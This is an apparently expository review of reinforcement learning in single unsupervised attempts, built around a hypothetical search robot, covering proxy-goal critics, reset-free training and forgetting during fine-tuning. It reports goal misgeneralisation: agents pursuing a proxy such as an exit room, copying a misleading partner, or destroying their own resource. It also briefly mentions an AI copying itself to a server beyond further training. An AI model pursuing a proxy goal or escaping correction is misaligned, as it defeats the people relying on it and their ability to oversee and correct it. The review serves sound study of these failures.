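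Only those two tasks resemble the search robot's situation. In the cheetah and kitchen tasks, the agent received informative rewards throughout its attempt, in addition to the discriminator's bonus. The evidence for QWALE with a reward only on completion is therefore limited to 17 successes in 20 runs, compared with 8 for fine-tuning. The three failures occurred even though every mistake was assumed to be recoverable.

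### Choosing among learned behaviours

Updating a network can be slow even when the updates go in the right direction. In *Adapt On-the-Go*, Chen, Chada and colleagues (2023) give a robot several trained behaviours and let it switch between them at every step. Their method, Robust Autonomous Modulation (ROAM), chooses using each behaviour's own critic, so it needs no separate selection network. The robot picks behaviour i in state s with probability proportional to exp(Vᵢ(s)), where Vᵢ(s) is the value estimate from behaviour i's critic.

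This choice would be unreliable if the critics overestimated the value of unfamiliar states, so the researchers train the critics a little further before deployment, adding a penalty when their values fail to identify which behaviour a recorded state came from. The penalty raises a behaviour's value in states it visited and lowers it in states that other behaviours visited. In one simulated setting, the average value fell from 746 to 543 in states that other behaviours visited and stayed at about 779 in a behaviour's own states.

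In tests on a real four-legged robot, ROAM chose among five behaviours: normal walking and four kinds of limping, each learned with a joint frozen in a different leg. None had been trained for the test tasks. When the robot pulled 6.2 kilograms of luggage tied to a back leg, ROAM often chose the limp learned with that leg's joint frozen, so the robot pulled with the other three legs. It finished in 25.7 seconds on average, compared with 45.3 for normal walking. With roller skates on its front feet, the robot finished in 27.3 seconds using ROAM but never reached the finish line using normal walking.

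These averages come from only three trials per task. The robot also fell or needed readjusting about once per run on the skates. The researchers count falls and readjustments together, so it is unclear how much help the robot received.

In the simulations, the speed came mostly from choosing among existing behaviours. In a test where the friction under the robot's feet changed, fine-tuning a single policy took 8,089 steps on average. Choosing among behaviours without further learning took 1,268, and choosing combined with fine-tuning took 1,018. A robot with a suitable repertoire may therefore need little learning during its attempt. The search robot's team could train behaviours for crawling, climbing and driving on dust, but if the robot headed for the exit room whichever behaviour it used, switching between them would only change how it got there.

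### What happens when resets become rare

Other researchers try to reduce resets during training. They usually want a policy that can do a task repeatedly, and they often use a second controller to prepare the scene for another try. Chen and colleagues ran one such method on the tabletop task, and it completed the task in only 3 of 10 runs. This research is still relevant to single attempts because it shows what goes wrong when nobody resets the scene.

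In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to fine-tune two large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Each of the 16 tasks required the robot to put an object on a receptacle. Unless the scene was reset, each task began where the previous one had ended. When the researchers reset the scene before every task, both policies succeeded 65% of the time. Their success rates fell to 37% and 25% with a reset after every four tasks, and to 0% and 2% with a reset after every 32.

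Part of the problem was that these policies had learned from demonstrations that usually began with the robot's arm in the same pose, and they did badly from other poses. Returning the arm to that pose between tasks, which needs no human help, raised one policy's success rate by 25 percentage points with resets every four tasks and by 10 points with resets every 32. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) saw the same effect on a small real arm, which failed five times out of five in continuous operation until they made it return to its starting pose between attempts.

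The more serious problem was that objects gradually scattered out of reach. From then on, every attempt earned zero reward and the policy had nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues raised success from 14% to 64% by resetting the scene whenever this happened. Training the policy to put objects back itself was no better than occasional scheduled resets, partly because the policy could still get permanently stuck while learning to do so. This violates the assumption that an agent can always recover, and in a single attempt nobody can reset the scene.

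Real robots also still need human help. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm chose its own practice tasks based on the state of its table. The eight tasks formed reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so finishing one made another possible. Practice raised the success rate from 55% to 71.9%. But in a typical six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to step in 30 times, mostly because an object had landed in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. A robot alone in a ruin might not recover from the first such incident.

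Wu and colleagues also found that policies trained with a reset after every four tasks did better in crowded layouts and on later tasks in a sequence than policies trained with a reset before every task. When objects overlapped, for example, one policy scored 64.3% with the less frequent resets and 55.2% with a reset before every task. This suggests that the search team should give its robot long practice runs in which it has to deal with the mess it has made, even though resets are available in the mock buildings.

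Some robots learn in a single deployment. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, built a platform, supported by six flexible struts, that learned to balance a puck at its centre. It learned in as little as 15 minutes, with no prior data or resets. When the researchers cut through three of the struts midway through training, the platform ended up balancing the puck almost as well as an intact one.

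The platform's reward was dense because it depended at every step on the puck's distance from the target. But when the target could be anywhere on the platform, the puck still often got stuck in a corner, where the robot learned almost nothing. The researchers had to start with targets near the centre and gradually spread them out.

*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023), which introduced one of the algorithms used on the platform, includes a theorem that an agent trained with that algorithm can learn a task in one attempt if it can learn it over many. The theorem relies on the agent being able to keep exploring all the relevant states, which is hard in practice when the platform's puck is stuck in a corner. The search robot might not have an easier version of its task to start with.

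### If the critic has learned a proxy

QWALE steers an agent towards states to which its critic assigns high value. This is useful if the critic has learned the intended goal, but in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a critic that assigned high value to being at the end wall, regardless of the coin. If the search robot's critic is similar, it will assign high value to the exit room whether or not the casualty is there.

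Suppose the frozen critic assigns a value of 0.9 to the exit room, 0.3 to the corridor where the robot is, and 0.1 to the ordinary office nearby where the casualty lies. For simplicity, suppose also that each kind of place is as common in the prior data as in the attempt so far, so p/o is 1.

| Place | Critic's value | Weight | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit room | 0.9 | e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 | 1.04 |
| Corridor | 0.3 | e^0 = 1 | 0.69 |
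| Office | 0.1 | e^−0.2 ≈ 0.8 | 0.60 |

The method gives the exit room the largest bonus, which draws the robot towards the proxy and away from the casualty. The robot would receive an additional reward of 1 for reaching the casualty, but it can learn this from the ruin only by getting there, when the task is already over. Experience in the ruin cannot correct the weights either, because they come from the frozen copy of the critic.

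This is an inference from the method's formulas, and the experiments did not test it. The tabletop task comes closest to testing it, because the mug always started in the same place in the prior data and then started somewhere else. An agent could have learned to reach for that place instead of for the mug. Chen and colleagues measured successes and the number of steps, which don't show whether any run failed for this reason.

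The robot might not stay in the exit room, either. Once it arrives, b rises to 0.9 and the room's weight falls to 1. If the robot stays until the room is ten times as common in the attempt as in the prior data, the bonus there falls to about 0.1. The robot could then get a higher bonus by leaving, since the bonus in a corridor with p/o still at 1 would be 0.44. It might come across the casualty while wandering through familiar kinds of places, but the method would not direct it there.

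The pull could also disappear. If the discriminator's input includes the casualty's position, it can distinguish every state in the ruin from the prior data, in which the casualty was always beside the exit. The bonus would then be close to zero everywhere and would not guide the robot. The outcome would depend on which features the discriminator learned to use.

The same concern applies to other methods that rely on a learned measure of success. Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, trained simulated robots that receive no reward after deployment. Each robot has a model of its actions' effects and a reward predictor. When the hardware breaks, the robot updates this model, keeps the reward predictor frozen, and practises in its own simulation.

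The tests used a rover with a locked wheel, a spacecraft that had lost three of its twelve thrusters, and a robot arm with a bent screwdriver. All three failed badly without adaptation. Adaptation restored part of their performance within an hour of operation, but they then became unstable and declined, especially the spacecraft and the arm. The researchers suspect that the updated model gradually drifted away from the representation that the reward predictor had learned to use, a problem related to forgetting during fine-tuning.

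A frozen reward predictor was useful for these robots because their hardware was damaged but their goal was right and had not changed. If the predictor had learned to predict reward in the exit room, the same procedure would presumably have taught a damaged robot new ways to get there. *GIFT* (2026) describes the general risk that a learned reward can assign arbitrary or misleading values to states outside its training data.

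Newer methods check their adaptations in other ways, but these checks don't necessarily test whether the robot is pursuing the right goal. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps each proposed update separate from the robot's working policy and adopts it only if later observations support it. This can reject an update based on wrong predictions of what the robot will see. But an update could still pass if the robot correctly predicts what it will see on its way to the exit room, even if that is the wrong goal.

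The robot agent in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) also continues after a failed action without a reset, by moving to a safe pose and looking at the scene again. It declares the task complete only when the scene matches the end of a demonstration. This check is sensible if the demonstration shows what matters. If every demonstration ended with a casualty beside an exit sign, the robot would still need a way to determine that the sign is irrelevant.

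## Which ways of correcting a wrong goal disappear in a single attempt?

In the mock buildings, a wrong goal is cheap to correct once somebody notices it. If the search robot parks in the exit room while the casualty lies elsewhere, a technician carries it back to the front door and the team changes its training. In the ruin, nobody can do either. The usual means of correction deal with different parts of the problem, and a single unsupervised attempt leaves little of any of them:

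| Means of correction | What it reveals or undoes | What a single attempt leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Undoes the results of a wrong turn, so that it costs one run and not the whole task | The robot's own ability to get back |
| Comparing repeated trials | Reveals whether a choice is a stable preference, an accident or a lack of skill | One run, with nothing to compare it to |
| A person who stops or relabels | Prevents further damage, or tells the agent that an outcome was wrong | Perhaps a recording to watch afterwards |
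| Retraining | Changes the goal, if the new training separates it from the proxy | Updates from the robot's own experience in the ruin |
| Reward feedback | Gives a lower score to an agent that pursues the proxy | Zeros until the task is complete |

### Resets, repetition, people and retraining

A reset allows another attempt once someone finds that the goal is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the error itself. Single-life learning replaces the reset with the assumption that the agent can escape from every state except success. This helps a robot that is stuck in rubble, but it does little for one whose policy has led it to the exit room, because the same policy gives it no reason to leave.

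Repeated trials show how consistently an agent chooses one goal over another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* used 100 episodes per pair of objects to measure this, and also counted the episodes in which an agent reached neither object within 200 steps. Suppose a search robot chose the exit room over a visible casualty 70% of the time. A hundred runs would measure that preference with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but a single run would have a 30% chance of ending at the casualty and giving no sign of the problem. Counting the episodes that reach neither object is also useful, because an agent that rarely reaches either probably lacks skill. If a robot gets stuck halfway through its only run, its path may fit both goals.

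A person watching the robot could stop it, which would prevent further damage but leave its goal unchanged. They could also relabel the outcome, telling the agent that what it treated as a success was a failure. This can change the goal, but only for later behaviour. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed systems to catch goal misgeneralisation before it becomes catastrophic, but add that someone must then work out how to change or retrain the model. If the robot's camera survives the ruin, the team can use the recording to improve the next robot, but that does not help the current casualty.

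Retraining can change the goal itself, though less reliably than one might expect. The simplified model in *Understanding Goal Generalisation* suggests why its agents still partly favoured their first target after 3 million steps of training on a second. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the target's features until the target as a whole reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, all values start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn:

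1. Training on a blue diamond gives blue a value of 2 and diamond a value of 2.
2. Training on a red diamond then starts at 2, because the agent already values diamonds. It adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond.
3. The red diamond is now worth 4, but the blue diamond is worth 2 + 3 = 5.

This agent would do well at its new task but still prefer its old target if it met both. No blue object appeared in the second stage, so the value of blue never fell. The numbers are invented, and in the fitted model some features can be easier to learn than others, but the mechanism is the same. If the old target were present as a distractor during the second stage, choosing it would reduce the agent's reward, and the target's value would fall. This fits the view of Abdel Sadek and colleagues that other remedies may work to the extent that they promote training in situations that distinguish the proxy from the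 true goal. In the ruin, the robot can learn only from the situations it happens to meet.

### What a long run of zeros reveals

A single attempt still has a reward, but it comes too late to correct a wrong goal. A robot heading to the casualty receives the same zero reward at each step as one heading to the wrong room, and the reward that would distinguish them arrives only when the attempt ends.

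The zeros do carry some information, because a robot with the right goal would probably have finished sooner or later. Suppose the team believes beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the goal is wrong. A robot with the right goal finds the casualty by step 20,000 with probability 0.5 and by step 50,000 with probability 0.8. A robot with the wrong goal never does. By Bayes' rule,

P(wrong goal | no reward by step t) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − F(t))]

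where p is the prior probability of a wrong goal and F(t) is the probability that a robot with the right goal has succeeded by step t. This gives

- after 20,000 steps: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18
- after 50,000 steps: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

So after 50,000 steps without reward, the goal is still more likely to be right than wrong. The probability of a wrong goal passes one half only once about 89% of robots with the right goal would have finished. If a robot with the wrong goal had a 30% chance of finding the casualty by accident within 50,000 steps, the probability of a wrong goal after 50,000 steps without reward would be only 0.28.

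The results of Chen and colleagues give an idea of realistic success rates. The estimates here assume that all their agents had the right goal, which the experiments did not check, and keep the prior probability of a wrong goal at 10%. In the tabletop task, 9 of 10 runs with QWALE succeeded within 200,000 steps, so a run without reward for that long would raise the probability of a wrong goal to 53%. In the point-mass task, only 1 of 10 fine-tuned agents succeeded, so 200,000 steps without reward would raise it to only 11%. Agents far from their training conditions often fail even with the right goal, so their failure is weak evidence of a wrong one.

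Waiting longer may not help much. About half of the QWALE runs in the point-mass task finished within roughly 1,700 steps, while two had not finished after 200,000. By the same calculation, the probability of a wrong goal would rise to 0.18 in the first 1,700 steps and reach 0.36 only after 200,000.

If the robot searches the ruin's exit room and receives no reward, that zero could be much more informative than the others, because it shows that the reward isn't for being in that room. An agent that tracked both explanations of its past rewards could then discard that one and keep looking. But the robot was never in an exit room without a casualty during training, so it had no chance to learn this response.

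### An agent that ignores its own reward

The agent that followed its partner round a set of coloured spheres shows that clearer feedback might not be enough either. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, built the agent to learn by watching others. The first sphere it enters always gives a reward of 1. After that, each correct sphere gives 1 and each wrong one gives −1. The correct order is a loop that the agent can follow in either direction, and with five spheres a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The agent's network doesn't change during a test, but it has a memory and its observations include its past rewards, so in principle it could notice a mistake and change its behaviour within the same episode.

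In one test, the partner bot followed a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent kept following it. In another, the bot demonstrated a wrong route and disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. In the later test by Shah and colleagues, the bot always went to a wrong sphere next, and the agent's average score over 100 episodes was far below a random policy's. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, point out that they did not design the agent to behave this way, so its behaviour is better evidence than an example built to fail.

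The reward was correct, frequent and visible to the agent, but in training a bad reward had never been a reason to stop following a partner. The agent had trained only with near-perfect experts, which Bhoopchand and colleagues blame for its behaviour. They propose, but did not test, training with a variety of partners, including clumsy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone.

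Agents can learn to use reward as evidence, though. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), the same team describes an agent trained on a simpler version of the task, with four spheres in a small, empty world. It first learned to follow the expert bot, then to remember the route after the bot had gone. Eventually it learned to try different orders and work out the correct one from the rewards, without needing the bot. But it needed the expert early in training. An agent that never had one learned to avoid the spheres, presumably because most guesses reduced its reward.

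The agent that followed bad partners was trained in worlds that became harder as it improved. In a test that varied only the size of the world, this rising difficulty kept the agent from reaching the stage of working out the order alone. The difficulty seems to have made it worthwhile to keep following the bot, so the variety that gave the agent robust skills may also have prolonged its dependence. The team doesn't report testing the more independent agent with a misleading partner, so it is unknown whether that agent would have abandoned one.

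The researchers needed repeated trials even to measure how much the agent relied on the bot. Their measure combines three scores, which the agent earns when the bot is present for the whole episode, for only the first half, and not at all. A single attempt would have given only one of these scores, and a high score with the bot present would have looked like mastery of the task.

### Would an agent that keeps learning correct itself?

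The follower's network was fixed during the tests. If the follower had kept training, the negative rewards should eventually have changed its policy. This suggests that goal misgeneralisation is only a problem for systems that stop learning.

In *low stakes alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano works out when this reasoning holds. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but it continues to train on the new data and adapts before the losses add up. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that pursues the intended goal, to the order of

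ρ × k × √T

Here ρ (rho) is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the delay before the system can learn from new data, and T is the number of decisions. If ρ and k are both 1, the total loss over 10,000 decisions is about 100 units, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions, the loss is about 0.001 per decision. The system still makes mistakes, but the average loss per decision falls as T grows.

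Mathematicians can prove such a bound for convex problems, a simple class of learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano has only informal reasons to expect something similar. The argument also needs a good estimate of how much each decision was worth. Christiano studies the low-stakes case so that he can work on finding a good objective without also having to deal with catastrophic mistakes, and he doesn't claim that real deployments are low-stakes.

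A single attempt with a sparse reward meets neither requirement. If one wrong move can end the rescue, ρ is as large as the total value at stake, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The robot also can't use the reward to estimate the worth of each decision, because the reward stays at zero until the last decision.

Shah and colleagues give a more general reply in a forum post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*. Each action a system takes can be treated as a test, and everything it has experienced so far as its training. An agent that learns continually therefore goes through a long series of tests and can pursue a wrong goal in any of them. The correction comes only after the action, and some actions prevent it. Their example is an AI system that runs a copy of itself on a server where no further training takes place. If the search robot drove into a lift shaft, it could not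 be corrected either.

Continued learning could also change a goal that was right to begin with. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses this risk for language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that a model that keeps learning in use is no longer the one evaluators tested.

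### The agent that cut down all its trees

Shah and colleagues illustrate their reply with their tree-chopping agent, which learns without resets. Its 10-by-10 grid starts with ten trees, and each one it chops down earns 1. New trees grow faster when more trees are standing. With n trees left, fewer than ten, the probability that a new one appears is

r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

In the main experiment, r_min is one in a million. The formula gives these rates:

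| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

Cutting the second-last tree slows regrowth somewhat, and cutting the last one almost stops it, so the best policy is to leave trees alone when they are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. At that stage, any improvement in chopping earned more reward, so the goals of chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably required the same changes. As the agent became competent, its reward rose to a peak. It kept chopping when only one to three trees were left, and in most copies of the grid it destroyed them all. A long period of almost no reward followed.

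The agent then learned to stop pursuing trees when three or fewer were left, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, it mostly ignored trees when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more, so the grid usually contained between six and nine. The researchers measured this by placing the agent in grids with a set number of trees and comparing its score with those of a random agent and one that always went for trees. They ran this test 100 times for each number of trees.

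The agent recovered partly because trees could regrow and partly because it ran in 256 copies of the grid at once, for efficiency, and learned from all of them. If every copy had lost its trees, a new one would still have appeared somewhere about every 3,900 steps, and in practice some copies were never completely bare. According to the regrowth formula, an agent alone in one bare grid would have waited a million steps on average for its next tree. Shah and colleagues did not run the experiment with a single copy.

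When they set r_min to zero, the agent again cut down every tree, and this time it never recovered.

The experiment supports part of the case for continued learning, because the agent first pursued a damaging policy and then found a sustainable one from its reward alone, without anyone stepping in. It also supports the reply, because the agent had to destroy nearly all its trees before it learned to spare them. It could then use that lesson only because the environment, not the learning method, made the chance of regrowth one in a million instead of zero. The experiment does not measure how often real agents would make such a mistake. The researchers built it to show the problem, after failing to get an agent to learn in a more complicated version that also had shields.

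The search robot is in a worse position than the tree-cutter even if it can undo every move. It can drive back out of the exit room, but the casualty may not survive the delay. The tree-cutter also received a reward for each tree and could keep learning from thousands of them, while the robot gets its first reward only when its task is over. To correct itself in time, the robot would have to learn from something other than success, such as the absence of a reward in the exit room.

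## How does adapting to new situations overwrite what was learned?

Suppose the search robot does learn from finding nobody in the exit room. The updates that teach it to look elsewhere also change how it behaves on stairs or in corridors, and it may need those skills later in the same attempt. Losing learned behaviour like this is called forgetting. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (the ability to learn new ones). If the robot never changed, it would forget nothing but couldn't adapt to the ruin.

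### How one update spreads to other situations

A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation. An update that improves the agent's action in one state therefore also changes its actions in other states, which is called interference. Further updates can repair the damage only if the agent keeps visiting those other states.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, show this with an agent that has only two parameters, w and b. The agent moves along a line of squares. In phase 1 it walks right to fetch an apple, and in phase 2 it walks left to bring the apple home. Each step in the correct direction earns 1 and each wrong step costs 1. The agent observes a single number, which is −c in phase 1 and c in phase 2, and it moves right with probability

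σ(w × observation + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The researchers trained the agent on phase 2 alone and then fine-tuned it on the whole task.

How much phase 1 interferes with phase 2 depends on c. An update that makes moving right more likely in phase 1 raises b by some amount g and changes w by −cg. The number inside σ then rises by g(1 + c²) in phase 1 and changes by g(1 − c²) in phase 2. At c = 1, phase 2 is unaffected. At c = 0.5, every rise of 1 in phase 1 brings a rise of 0.6 in phase 2, so the agent unlearns how to walk home as it learns to walk to the apple. Consistent with this calculation, smaller values of c led to more forgetting and less success in the experiments. Forgetting was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent rarely reached phase 2 early in training.

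Nobody can trace interference this exactly in a large network. However, *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that updates for a new task tend to change a network's parameters in the directions to which the old task is most sensitive. Random changes caused negligible forgetting.

### Skills that the agent needs later

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of a task into two groups. The agent can easily reach CLOSE states from its starting point, but it can reach FAR states only by getting through CLOSE ones. In the ruin, CLOSE might be a crawl space full of rubble, and FAR the intact offices behind it. They describe two cases in which an agent forgets how to behave in FAR states:

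- In a **state coverage gap**, the agent behaves well in FAR but has not learned how to behave in CLOSE. The robot can search offices but has never been in a crawl space, and while it learns to crawl, it forgets how to search.
- In an **imperfect cloning gap**, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of one that does well everywhere. Its small errors add up, so it rarely gets as far as FAR. While training corrects its behaviour in CLOSE, its behaviour in FAR gets worse.

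Their two-state example makes the coverage gap precise. An agent starts in a poor state, s₀, and can move to a good state, s₁. Every step that ends in s₁ earns 1, staying in s₀ earns 0, and going back from s₁ to s₀ costs 1. A single parameter θ, between 0 and 1, controls the agent's behaviour in both states. It moves from s₀ to s₁ with probability θ, and once in s₁ it stays there with probability f = 2|θ − 0.5|. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of starting in s₀ is

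v₀ = 10θ(0.1 + 0.9f) / (1 − 0.9f + 0.9θ)

which gives these results:

| θ, the chance of moving to the good state | f, the chance of staying there | Value of starting in s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The agent previously trained only in s₁, which left it at θ = 0, where it never leaves the good state. When it now starts in s₀, it has to raise θ to improve. Each increase makes it more likely to reach the good state but less likely to stay there. At θ = 1/9 the two effects cancel out and learning stops. The value is then 2.22, although 10 is attainable, and the chance of staying in the good state has fallen from 1 to 0.78. A method that only makes small improvements won't reach the best policy, because the agent would first have to pass through worse ones. If a separate parameter had kept the chance of staying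 at 1, the value would have risen to 10.

The example of an imperfect cloning gap uses different rewards and a different formula for f. The agent starts close to the best policy, but a small error in θ causes learning to move it away from that policy. The chance of moving from s₀ to s₁ drops from about 0.95 to 0.08, yet the final value is 9.93 out of a possible 10, because staying in s₀ now yields almost as much reward. An agent can therefore abandon a behaviour almost completely with hardly any effect on its score.

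### What happened in games and on a robot arm

Wołczyk and colleagues found both gaps in larger experiments. One used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with sparse rewards in which the player moves through rooms full of traps. The researchers trained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then had it play from the first room. The agent took about 20 million steps to start reaching Room 7 again, and by then its success rate there had dropped considerably. The rate improved with practice but did not return to its earlier level.

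In another test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object round a wall, all in one episode. It could already do the last two tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, it did about as badly as an arm trained from scratch. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the last task had fallen to zero, although the network still gave some of the correct actions a high probability. Even partial forgetting can cause failure when a task needs a long series of correct moves. Larger networks also forgot, and forgetting was worse when the unfamiliar part of the task was larger.

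The imperfect cloning gap appeared in *NetHack*, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon. The agent was a network trained on 115 billion recorded steps to imitate a rule-based program. It scored just over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, while the program often went deeper. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the agent's score, and the score did not recover.

All these agents had many episodes to relearn what they had lost. The search robot might get through the crawl space only once, and would then have to search the offices with whatever skill it had left. Fine-tuning can lead an agent away from familiar states during a single attempt, and forgetting could leave it less capable when it returns to them. This is an inference, because none of these experiments limited the agent to one attempt.

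### Three penalties for forgetting

The usual remedy is to penalise changes during fine-tuning that might damage the agent's old behaviour. Wołczyk and colleagues tested three such penalties. In the formulas, θ* and π* are the parameters and policy before fine-tuning, and θ and π are the current ones.

- **Elastic weight consolidation:** Σ Fᵢ(θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)², summed over all parameters. Fᵢ measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to parameter i, so changing an important parameter costs more.
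- **Behavioural cloning:** the average of KL(π*(s) ‖ π(s)) over stored states s from earlier training.
- **Kickstarting:** the same average, but over the states that the agent is visiting now.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)], summed over all actions a

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the old policy turns left at a junction 95% of the time and the new one turns left 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.49. If the new policy turns left 5% of the time, the divergence rises to 2.65.

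Kickstarting worked best in *NetHack*, where it raised the score to over 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network. The old policy was a reasonable guide there, even on the first level. Kickstarting failed completely when there was a coverage gap, because it made the agent copy the old policy in states where that policy had never learned what to do. It also can't protect skills for places the agent has not yet reached. In *NetHack*, for example, agents with kickstarting had trouble keeping their ability to solve Sokoban, a puzzle branch deeper in the dungeon.

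Behavioural cloning protects such skills because the agent keeps practising them on stored states. It was the best method for both coverage gaps, and the robot arm trained with it completed all four tasks 80% of the time. However, it needs stored data and will probably fail for any skill the data do not cover.

Elastic weight consolidation doesn't need old data during fine-tuning. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than the other suitable methods, and in *NetHack* the agent's performance still declined after a while. Its penalty only discourages changes to the network's weights, so a strong enough reward can outweigh it.

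An agent can also keep old examples in its training data, if its algorithm can learn from them. The single-life method of Chen and colleagues trains on old and new experience together, although they introduced it to guide the agent and did not measure forgetting.

To retain an old behaviour while learning a new one, a network must also be able to represent both. In the two-state example, a penalty for becoming less likely to stay in the good state would stop learning even earlier, because any change to the single parameter that improves one behaviour harms the other.

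Score is an imperfect measure of progress in *NetHack*. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that expert players can finish the game with a low score. The agent with 10,000 points also explored more of the dungeon, but its doubled score doesn't mean it was twice as close to winning.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

Some recent studies suggest that forgetting is a smaller problem for large pre-trained models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. They trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They then tested abilities the new training had not covered, such as opening and closing drawers. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had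 preserved more of the old abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to where the training examples come from. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own correct answers, which in the simplest case leaves A at 67% and B at 33%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all give answer B would move the model to 100% B. Both trained models would always answer correctly, but the divergence from the original model is 0.11 after reinforcement learning and 1.20 after fine-tuning. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that when the reward is either 0 or 1, a standard form of reinforcement learning finds the successful policy closest to the original one.

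The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose training answers that kept the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model, which it tends to do by default.

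Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found very little forgetting in large robot models that learned a series of tasks from sparse rewards. On three sets of tasks, average success on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 percentage point after training on later ones, and on one set it rose by 2.4 points. Elastic weight consolidation, a method meant to reduce forgetting, lowered final success on one set from 81.2% to 66.1%. The researchers attribute the stability to the combination of a large pre-trained model, updates restricted to a small number of added parameters, and learning from the model's own current behaviour. Removing any one of these significantly increased forgetting.

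This may explain why the earlier agents forgot so much more. The *NetHack* agent also learned from its own current behaviour, but its network was much smaller and its fine-tuning was not restricted in this way. The studies also differ in what they measure, since Hu and colleagues test whether a robot can still do earlier tasks, while Wołczyk and colleagues test whether an agent keeps the skills it will need later in its current task.

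Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, think that some of the encouraging results came from tasks that were too familiar to the models. They trained an image-and-text model on five recent tasks in turn. The model forgot less with the best standard reinforcement learning method than with supervised fine-tuning, but it still forgot a lot. With reinforcement learning, average accuracy fell from 70.1% right after training on each task to 55.9% after all five. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

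Many reinforcement learning methods include a KL penalty, but they calculate it on the current task, as kickstarting does. Luo and colleagues found that this did not reliably prevent forgetting. What limits the loss is the divergence on the old task:

loss on the old task ≤ B√(HD/2)

If possible rewards span a range of 1 and the average divergence per token (a word or part of a word) is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.16 for answers of up to 50 tokens, but the limit rises to 0.71 for answers of up to 1,000 tokens. Over a long task, even a small average change in behaviour leaves room for a large loss. One proposed method discourages changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, and it ended with an average accuracy of 67.3%.

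*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports another result that the KL explanation does not easily explain. A model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities and internal structure than one trained by supervised fine-tuning, even though its outputs had diverged more. The studies generally agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they do not agree on why, or on whether other protection against forgetting is still needed.

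### Losing a skill, a restraint or a goal

The search robot might forget a skill, such as climbing stairs, or a restraint, such as keeping away from open lift shafts, much as language models can lose some of their safety training. It might also forget a goal and start to pursue something else while remaining competent.

Most experiments measure forgetting as a fall in performance. Pan and colleagues give a standard formula, which takes the success rate on a task just after training on it and subtracts the success rate after all later training, counting negative results as zero. This works for skills but can miss a change of goal. If the robot switched from "reach the casualty" to "go to the exit room", or the other way round, its success rate in the original mock buildings would stay the same. Its measured forgetting would therefore be zero whether the switch corrupted its goal or corrected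 it.

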